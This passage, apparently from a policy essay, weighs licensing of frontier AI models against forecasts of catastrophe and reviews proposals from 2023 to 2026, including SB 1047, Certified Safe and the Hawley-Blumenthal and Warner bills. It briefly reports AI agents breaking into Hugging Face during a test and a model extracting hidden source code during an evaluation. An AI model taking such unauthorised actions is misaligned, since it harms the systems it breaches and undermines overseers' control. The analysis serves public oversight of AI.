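That leaves judgement, which people normally check against a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor show that this works badly for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another standard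 measure. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers by a factor of thousands and still have an excellent record.

That result depends on scoring rare and common events together. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the 1% was probably too high, because if it were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening. So we can check whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general with hundreds of forecasts rather than millions. But this would not validate estimates of AI catastrophe, because skill at predicting bank failures or volcanic eruptions may not carry over to AI.

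The Forecasting Research Institute's own results also support the objection. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts' better forecasts on these AI questions are a weak reason to trust them more about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views of the long-run risks.

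Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is unlimited for a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so someone with a wide range of estimates in mind does better to report the upper end.

Their final argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess does not provide one. They therefore place the burden of evidence on whoever wants the restriction. They do not address the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk.

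### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt inventions much more slowly than laboratories produce them. If so, there will be time to correct mistakes. Since nobody can estimate the risk, they want governments to favour resilience, meaning the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. They would place most defences against misuse outside the model. An email provider, for instance, can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

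Critics also argue that restricting who may build powerful AI makes society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few licensed models, one flaw affects everyone, and defenders get less practice at dealing with capable systems.

Resilience is attractive because it helps at almost any level of risk, but it depends on the damage being survivable and arriving slowly enough for people to respond. Stronger email filters and backup power do little against a pathogen that has already spread. If AI progress were as fast as in FRI's faster scenario, the decades of adjustment might not be available. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore also relies on a forecast about speed, though that forecast has the advantage of being more testable than a probability of extinction.

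### Does doing nothing also assume a probability?

The usual reply is that a legislature that allows every release is acting as if it believed the danger were small enough to justify doing so, even if it refuses to estimate that danger. Aryeh Englander made a version of this argument in a comment at AI Snake Oil, asking the authors how they could be confident that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. He added that policies should work well whether the risk is high or negligible.

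I think Englander is right about the inconsistency, and the essay would be stronger without that claim. His point shows that neither side can appeal to ignorance alone, but it doesn't establish that licensing is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that liberty is the default when nobody knows, but that is a political principle, and someone who cares more about protection from other people's risks could choose the opposite default.

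Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that assigning probabilities to unique events is useful and can help policymakers. One benefit is accountability, because forecasters who state numbers about AI progress can be shown publicly to be wrong. FRI's results limit this benefit, since the people who did better on short-run questions did not share any particular view of extinction.

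Another suggestion is to use ranges. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a risk of about 1.6% from out-of-control AI but warns that averages mislead when the plausible values span several orders of magnitude. Ranges are good for describing what people believe, but they make less difference to a single yes-or-no decision, because the gate formula multiplies p by a fixed loss. A legislator who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should act exactly as if it were 1%. Ranges help when the decision can change later, or when some measure does well across the whole range. Good security for model weights probably does, but refusing a release doesn't, because its value changes from negative to positive within the range.

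Other regulators act on contested risks that they have never observed. After the North Sea flood of 1953, Dutch engineers designed the defences of central Holland for a surge expected once in 10,000 years, although they had less than a century of reliable measurements. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", though it names none of them. But the Dutch engineers could extrapolate from records of smaller surges produced by the same sea. It is an open question whether smaller AI incidents can be used in the same way.

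### Tiny chances of vast losses

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the use of extinction estimates to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal bliss outweighs any earthly cost. If extinction counts as an infinite loss because it prevents every future life, any probability of it above zero justifies any restriction.

Supporters of licensing can avoid infinities by counting only people now alive. L is still very large, so a very small p is enough to justify licensing. The more serious difficulty is that a large L multiplies errors on both sides. As L grows, the model's benefits become negligible by comparison, and all that matters is whether licensing makes catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose a model has a 0.003% chance of being dangerous and the test catches 60% of dangerous models. Licensing then prevents 0.0018 percentage points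 of risk. If it also gave a careless foreign rival a lead that added 0.002 points, licensing would do harm on balance, however large L was, and nobody can measure effects that small.

A tiny probability of catastrophe gives a reason to take a measure only if the measure is known to reduce the risk. Supporters of licensing need the probability to be large enough that the benefit of catching dangerous models clearly exceeds the plausible side effects.

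### What the 2026 incidents change

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. The human surveys above were all done before this; the most recent, FRI's panel, closed in June.

The incidents are evidence about only some of the steps to a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes breaking the risk into intermediate quantities that researchers can study, such as a system's autonomy, its access to the outside world, its persistence and society's capacity to recover. As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe by 2030 requires models that attack real systems without authorisation (30% likely), the ability to cause mass deaths (5%) and the failure of every attempt to stop them (20%).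 Multiplying these gives 0.3%, the panel's median. If the July breach convinces the forecaster that the first step is now certain, the estimate rises to 1%. Someone who had already put the first step at 90% would move only from 0.9% to 1%. The same news could therefore change one expert's estimate much more than another's.

The incidents provide much less evidence about mass deaths. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science. He compares making a virus to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole structure collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a much smarter system could trick a person into building the virus, but the breach is not evidence for either view.

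No one can yet extrapolate from small AI incidents to large ones the way the Dutch did with storm surges. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend line through deaths caused by AI would have too few data points and would probably give a very low risk of extinction. It would also describe current systems, but the worry is about future ones.

Incidents may even reduce the risk by prompting people to act. Some of FRI's forecasters gave low estimates because they expected warning events to bring protective laws before 10% of the population died. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. An opponent of licensing therefore can't simply cite the panel's 0.3% as a reason for having no law. A legislature needs two forecasts, one with licensing and one without.

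FRI now has an ensemble of AI models forecast such risks every week, which makes frequent updates easy. But when the institute tested models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The models' agreement with human experts also adds little support. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question, but models learn from much the same text, so their answers can hardly count as 241 separate judgements.

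### The range of p that favours approval

Turning a forecast into p takes some rough assumptions. Suppose developers release 100 frontier models by the end of 2030, the risk is spread evenly among them, and each safe one is worth $200 billion, as before. At $1 million per life, less than a tenth of the value American agencies use, a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would cost about $800 trillion.

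With the informative test, licensing does best under the earlier formula when p is between about 0.004% and 0.056%. Over 100 models, that is a chance of catastrophe by 2030 of between about 0.4% and 5.6%. Having no rule does better below that range, and a ban does better above it. FRI asked the same question about 2030 in both its tournament and its panel, so their medians can be compared directly with this range.

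| Forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | Median | What the formula favours |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | No rule |
| Panel experts, slow progress | 0.08% | No rule |
| Panel experts, overall | 0.3% | No rule, narrowly |
| Tournament domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | No rule, narrowly |
| Panel experts, rapid progress | 1% | Licensing |

A ban would be preferable on Hubinger's figure, since extinction is a loss ten times larger and his probability is well above the upper limit. People who accept the highest estimates should not be satisfied with a gate whose test misses 40% of dangerous models.

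The two narrow results could easily go the other way. If the average safe model is worth $20 billion, the range falls to between 0.04% and 0.6%, which includes the panel's overall median. If half of the catastrophes prevented would happen anyway through someone else's model, the range rises to between 0.8% and 11%, which the rapid-progress forecast only just reaches. I would put more weight on these two quantities than on another survey, because economists and intelligence agencies have at least some evidence about them.

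Whether licensing is the best choice depends as much on the quality of the test as on the forecast. The weaker test rejects 50% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. With that test, licensing is the best choice only if the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is between 2% and 3%, and none of the medians in the table is in that range.

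## The first licensing proposals and model acts, 2023 and 2024

Licensing can do better than both a ban and no rule only if the authority has a reasonably good test. When detailed licensing proposals for AI began to appear in 2023, evaluators had very few tests for dangerous capabilities. The proposers knew this but disagreed about what an authority should do in the meantime. Some would have let a developer release a model of doubtful safety under supervision, and others would have made the developer wait until the doubts were resolved. None of their licensing schemes became law.

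### Standards first, licences later

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee that the United States needed a licensing regime for large models. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified in favour of licensing the following month. In July *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

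They did not think that any existing model was dangerous enough to need a licence. They argued that dangerous capabilities could appear in the next generation without warning, and that it would be "prudent for regulators to assume" this. They gave no probability, but their judgement is open to the same objection as a numerical estimate, that it is too unreliable to guide policy. They also argued that developers could not reliably stop users from misusing a released model, or keep its capabilities to themselves. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked within a week of release.

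The paper recommends that governments organise the writing of safety standards, make developers report what they are building, and enforce the standards. Licensing is the strictest of its enforcement options. Anderljung and colleagues thought it would be too burdensome for the models of 2023 and would suit only the highest-risk activities. A licence could be required for release alone, as with medicines, or for development too. As precedents for licensing development, the paper cites experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and the US federal programme that registers laboratories holding dangerous pathogens.

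They also wrote that a government would need agreed standards, evaluation methods to apply them, and expert staff before it could license anything, and none of these existed in adequate form. Because no one could tell before training whether a model would be dangerous, they suggested a compute threshold above which the rules would apply, and gave 10^26 training operations as an example. A year later Jonas Schuett, one of the 24, and other colleagues wrote in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that it was "still unclear what requirements should be imposed on frontier AI developers".

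Under this plan, a developer could release a model even if the evidence of severe risk was inconclusive. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that reads the scientific literature as well as a person but cannot produce new insights. Its developer could release it while limiting who receives the weights and monitoring carefully for new techniques that make it more dangerous. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the regulator could reclassify it as posing no severe risk. Only a model with severe risks that nobody could confidently mitigate would stay unreleased.

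A year without incident is weak evidence of safety. But Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which keeps the release of a hosted model partly reversible.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. The order did not require companies to get government approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

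### Two calls for federal licences

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a US AI law. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, as well as models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

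These conditions concern a company's procedures rather than its results. A developer that tested diligently but learned nothing conclusive would have met the testing condition, and the framework does not specify whether the oversight body could then refuse the licence. The framework never became a bill in that form, although both senators proposed different legislation on the subject in 2025.

In autumn 2023, Encode Justice, a movement of nearly 900 young people, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, sent congressional leaders an open letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They backed licensing along the lines of the Blumenthal-Hawley plan, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. They also asked Congress not to authorise the deployment of an advanced system unless its developer could demonstrate that it was "ethical,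 fair, safe, and reliable" and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks.

This rule puts the whole burden of proof on the developer, which comes close to a ban while most evaluations are inconclusive. Requiring proof on five points makes this worse. If a harmless model had an 80% chance of satisfying the authority on each point, and the five judgements were independent, only about a third of harmless models would get a licence. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted to unite people worried about present harms such as bias with people worried about extinction, so a single licence covering both made political sense. But it would have refused more harmless models than a licence limited to catastrophic risk.

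In May 2024, four of the senators the groups had written to, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy that did not propose licensing.

### Three drafts in detail

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, set out a three-tier licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. *Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft types.

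| Draft | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Four tiers of concern, based on measures such as training compute and benchmark scores | A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration |
| ControlAI | Training above 10^25 operations; data centres above 10^17 operations per second; applications built on a licensed model | A bipartisan commission that the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
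| *Certified Safe* | Planned training above 10^26 operations | A board of agency officials and independent experts |

The Center for AI Policy's bill required a permit for systems in the higher tiers. Applicants had to satisfy the agency that they had dealt with major security risks, so missing evidence counted against them. The bill gave narrow tools such as fraud detectors and self-driving cars a fast track and gave the government emergency powers to halt dangerous AI work. No member of Congress introduced it. In May 2025 the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, was asking the public for donations to keep the group open.

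ControlAI proposed separate licences for training large models, running data centres, and building applications on licensed models. Developers would have to submit detailed plans for reducing a model's risks, including a way to shut it down. Data centres would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. Companies building applications would have to declare each one's purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one already licensed and added no significant capability. Fees from the regulated companies would fund the agency, as industry fees partly fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

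The thresholds cover existing models and small data centres. By most estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had already passed the licensing threshold of 10^25 operations. A data centre running at 10^17 operations per second needs only about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips and would take more than three years to train a model to that threshold. Licensing such small centres is presumably meant to stop developers from splitting a large training run among them.

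A lack of safety evidence matters most under the plan's prohibitions, which would apply even to models below the thresholds. One is meant to forbid developing or deploying a system unless its maker can present a robust safety case. (The printed text says "cannot", an obvious error.) Another would forbid using AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, that would ban work that was already routine, such as Google's use of AI to design neural networks. In addition to the licensing requirement, a board of experts would define the thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down.

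Congress did not create the agency. ControlAI had wanted to turn the AI Safety Institute into the regulator. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside the department and had no licensing powers.

### Certification on the model of aircraft

*Certified Safe* describes most fully how an approval would work from day to day. Any model above its threshold, which no existing model had reached, would need two main approvals. The hypothetical agency could also cover a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.

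To get the first approval, which comes before training, the developer describes the model, its training data and schedule, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It must also predict, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at several points during training, and explain the prediction. The agency would probably reject an application whose predictions it could not verify. During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model against these predictions. If a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through and was still improving quickly, the board could pause the run. A developer would risk such a pause if it predicted too little, and would pay for unnecessary security if it predicted too much.

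While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The agency, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the board cannot verify that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more tests or arguments. If it concludes that the model cannot meet the requirement, the developer may change the model and repeat many of the tests, or plan a narrower deployment to which the requirement does not apply.

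The FAA's requirements are very specific. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it reaches 400 feet on take-off. Engineers can measure a plane's climb gradient, and they know why falling short of the minimum is dangerous. The corresponding example for AI is a low rate of harmful answers on a social bias benchmark. Nobody knows what benchmark score would show that a model cannot help start an epidemic.

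*Certified Safe* calls for each requirement to have tests that rarely fail a compliant model or pass a non-compliant one, and it describes a requirement without such tests as "untenable". It also calls for the full list of requirements to be enough to give high confidence that release is safe. An agency cannot meet both conditions for dangers that nobody can test reliably. If it leaves such a danger off the list, it approves models without checking for it, and if it keeps the danger on the list, it refuses every model. The paper softens the conflict by allowing requirements for which tests will "soon exist", by starting with broad principles, and by letting developers combine several kinds of evidence into an argument, but each of these would leave the board to rely on its own judgement.

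*Certified Safe* also makes the FAA's record look better than it should by counting only the two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and mid-2024. That count leaves out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX planes, a model the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had mature tests and decades of experience, but its approval process still missed a fatal fault in a new control system.

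### SB 1047 in California

California came closest to enacting a law that barred developers from releasing dangerous models. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models of similar performance.

The first version made developers assess their own models. Before training, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had, or would come close to having, a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties, or helping them carry out a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and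 for later modifications by others. It then certified its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

The state did not have to approve anything, so this was not a licensing requirement. A developer that could not rule out a hazard could still train the model if it could shut the system down completely, protected it from theft and followed a written safety protocol. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. A developer that lacked evidence of safety therefore had extra duties, and it made the first judgement about whether they were enough.

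A later version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but in August legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". The change matters a great deal when tests are weak. A developer with inconclusive results may be unable to give reasonable assurance about its model. It could still meet the duty of reasonable care, which concerns its own conduct, by running the best available tests and acting sensibly on the results.

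The August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for careless safety practices before any harm occurred or became imminent, but could still try to persuade a judge to order a company to stop. By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

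The first point is correct, but it is an argument for an additional law. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their plan because a company that builds a model to design toxins knows what it is making, and more targeted rules can deal with it, whereas a general-purpose model can surprise its developer. The second point is more fundamental because it rejects regulating a model before anyone has put it to a particular use.

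Newsom set up a working group of academics, which reported in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, release a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of serious incidents. Unlike Wiener's first proposal 19 months earlier, SB 53 does not ask developers to rule out a danger, only to describe how they look for it, so inconclusive tests do not prevent release.

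### Can anyone enforce a licence?

Opponents of SB 1047 drew on arguments that critics had made against licensing a year earlier. In June 2023, a month before the Anderljung paper, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay calling licensing neither feasible nor effective. Licensing is meant to keep dangerous capabilities in a few trustworthy hands, they argued, and this works only as long as nobody else can afford to train a similar model. Training costs for a given capability were falling quickly, and capable open models were already available. Criminals and hostile governments would not apply for licences, so the rule would bind the people least likely to misuse a model and make everyone else depend on a few companies.

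Figures from supporters of licensing back up the point about cost. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters, performed worse than a 7-billion-parameter model from the end of 2023. It also reports that the computing power used in training grows more than fourfold a year and that algorithms improve at a similar rate. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of four each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below every numerical threshold in the drafts.

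Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, also pointed out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that the chips used to train models are the same ones used to play computer games. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet to train a model, as they have for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. A regulator determined to prevent this would have to put monitoring into everybody's computer.

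Supporters can answer that a licence at the frontier does not need to contain a capability forever, because it would let an authority examine the capability when it first appears, perhaps two years before small groups can reproduce it. The most capable models also keep getting more expensive, from about $600,000 for the largest training run in 2017 to over $100 million in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, and spending on that scale is hard to hide. Nobody had yet shown that volunteers' home computers could match a large data centre, and Howard concedes that organising them would be difficult.

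This answer makes licensing a way to gain time. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the compute threshold automatically as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring in more developers until the agency was overwhelmed or the rule covered university laboratories. The two years help only if someone uses them to defend against the new threat, by screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing vulnerable software. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather fund those defences directly. The reply is that a government can both license developers and fund defences, and that defences take time to build.

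### Would licensing concentrate power?

Howard had given feedback on the Anderljung paper, and his essay grew out of a critical review of it. In his main argument, he grants supporters of licensing their biggest assumption, that AI will become enormously powerful.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. The only way to make the model safe for the public is to keep it inside a company and offer everyone else a restricted service. But people with the full model can adapt it freely, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else grows. If the technology is as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, those few people could become stronger than governments. People who want power would then try to steal the model, get a job at the company or influence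 the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become "the most powerful group in the world".

He also applies the argument about irreversibility to licensing itself. He argues that licensing will have been a nuisance if AI's progress stalls, but will have created a concentration of power that may be impossible to undo if progress continues. He would instead regulate applications, hold people liable for misuse, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He wants open models so that experts everywhere can find and fix dangers.

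Anderljung and colleagues admit that licensing could centralise power, that governments could abuse it and that companies could capture the regulator. They propose enforcing competition law, supporting wide access to low-risk systems, drawing on independent experts, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. These are sensible but modest precautions against the outcome Howard describes.

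A stronger answer is that most of the concentration would occur without licensing. Few organisations can spend $100 million on a training run, and the leading companies already kept their best models to themselves. Without licensing, they have the same private access and no outside authority inspects them. Licensing would rule out an open model at the frontier and perhaps keep out some new competitors, so how much it adds to concentration depends on how close open models would otherwise come. According to Howard, the best open models in July 2023 matched the cheaper commercial models but not GPT-4.

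The dispute also depends on whether a company needs a licence to develop a model or only to release it. If only release requires a licence, a company can still use an unexamined model internally, which is the advantage that worries Howard. Requiring a licence for development would cover internal models, but it would also give the board a say in who may build them.

Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do harm only when someone uses them, has held up less well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone outside the company had a say. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but then regulating use would have to cover what companies do with their own models before release, which is close to the purpose of a development licence.

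### Does a regulator know enough?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by the Stanford researcher Neel Guha and his co-authors, raised the hardest objection to answer. It examined whether governments could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. To license models, an agency has to define an acceptable model, turn the definition into criteria that can be checked, and employ people able to check them. Computer scientists had not agreed on such criteria, and the people who understood frontier models mostly worked for the companies that made them. An agency in this position might grant licenses on the basis of paperwork, or let the largest companies write the standards. One of the co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later helped to lead Newsom's working group.

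Supporters reply that requiring approval reduces what the agency needs to know, because the developer has to produce the evidence and the agency has to find its weaknesses, which is easier than starting from nothing. They add that the requirement makes companies hand over information they would otherwise keep private, and that only a few models a year would cross the threshold.

They also point to the history of drug regulation, which opens *Certified Safe*. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before sale, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object to a new drug, and it did not make clinical trials of effectiveness compulsory until 1962. The FDA began with limited powers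 and gained much of its expertise by reviewing applications.

The comparison fails because nobody has invented the test that frontier AI would need. In 1937 the American Medical Association's laboratory found the poison in the medicine using methods the manufacturer could have used before selling any of it, so Congress had only to require an existing test. If such a test existed for frontier AI, Guha and his co-authors' objection would lose much of its force, because a government could hire people to run it and raise salaries if necessary. *Certified Safe* in effect accepts that the test is missing, since its first urgent recommendation is for agencies, companies and researchers to improve evaluation techniques before an approval system begins.

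## Bills that make government testing a condition of release

*Certified Safe* recommended improving evaluation techniques before starting an approval system. Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had called for licences, proposed a way to do this in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They introduced the bill in the Senate on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would require developers to submit their largest models to a federal testing programme, and the government would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight.

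### Participation without a pass mark

The bill covers any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress would therefore have to vote each time it wanted to lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Covered developers would have to take part and hand over whatever materials the department needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. These duties would begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting them, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would take in enough in about a week to cover a year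 of minimum fines, though the bill sets no maximum.

Deployment means giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not stop a company from using an untested model internally. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for examination before internal as well as external deployment.

The department would test how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", using testers as skilled as real attackers and, where feasible, independent assessors. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill attaches no consequence to the report, so a developer that took part could release a model that did badly on every test. Invalid tests would mislead Congress and perhaps the developer, but they would not block a safe model or clear a dangerous one.

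However, the bill does not define participation and sets no deadline for the tests. The department could argue that a developer has not participated until testing is complete, or keep asking for more material. A shortage of testers could then delay a model's release indefinitely, and the bill provides no new money to hire them. The bill could also be read to let a developer that had enrolled and answered every request release its model before the first test. *Review* (2025), a post about the bill on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, finds that it grants no power of regulatory oversight but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into an active one.

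Congress could not simply add a pass mark to the current bill. The bill counts any case in which a system acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope as an adverse incident. GPT-5.6 Sol had such an incident when it extracted hidden source code during METR's evaluation, and probably every frontier model has them sometimes. The broad definition helps researchers collect data, but an authority that refused every model with such incidents would probably refuse them all.

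The decision about licensing would come later. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. It would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

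The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the bill's latest action. Part of a much longer draft AI law from Sen. Blackburn's office has the same headings as the bill on the obligation to participate and the evaluation programme.

### Warner's two bills and the voluntary accord

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on 21 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would give the testing role to the National Security Agency (NSA).

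| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Warner's July bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training above 10^26 operations | High performance, actual or after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health |
| Access before release | Materials on request, no set period | Weights and supporting software, at least 21 days before |
| Minimum fine | $1 million a day | $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply |
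| What the developer gets back | A formal report on risks | Voluntary security guidance |

Warner's July bill gives the NSA time to review a model before release but no power to block it. If the NSA found on the twentieth day that a model could help shut down a power grid, it could advise the developer, but the developer could still release the model the next day. A developer that skipped the review could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access, though withdrawal would achieve little if the developer had already published the weights.

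The bill's definition of a frontier model addresses Newsom's complaint that size is a poor guide to danger, because it would cover a small model with a dangerous skill. Applying the definition requires measuring that skill. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop evaluations to determine which capabilities count, but the bill sets no deadline for them. The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" also makes coverage depend on what evaluators could draw out of a model with more effort, which is the elicitation gap. A weak test would therefore cause trouble earlier than under a licensing gate, because a developer could honestly conclude that its model was outside the law and never submit it.

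The July bill would let companies that run critical infrastructure try an unreleased model against their own systems in a secure NSA facility. This would be useful even without a valid test of the model, because a water company that found a flaw could repair it without anyone deciding whether the model was safe overall. Three weeks is a short time for such repairs, though.

In September Warner introduced a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board and give the government 45 days of access to models before release. President Trump's June 2026 executive order had asked developers to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days.

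The bill would amount to licensing only if the board could refuse permission to release a model at the end of the 45 days. If the board only had access to the model, it would be in the same position as the NSA under the July bill. A board that could refuse release would also need a rule for models whose results were still inconclusive on day 45.

The Senate did not debate this. On 29 September Warner asked it to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office, and Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection shows little about how a vote would have gone. Cruz also chaired the Commerce Committee, which had received the Hawley-Blumenthal bill exactly a year earlier.

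On the same day, Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP describes its measures as largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it does not rule out regulation. Neither the accord nor the two bills with published testing rules makes release depend on a good test result. A company can refuse an auditor's request under the accord without breaking any law, but under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, refusing to cooperate with the Energy Department would cost it at least $1 million a day and make release illegal.

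### From notice to approval in phases

A legislature could also plan to turn such duties into a licensing requirement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four phases, each of which begins with a duty to inform the government and becomes stricter over time.

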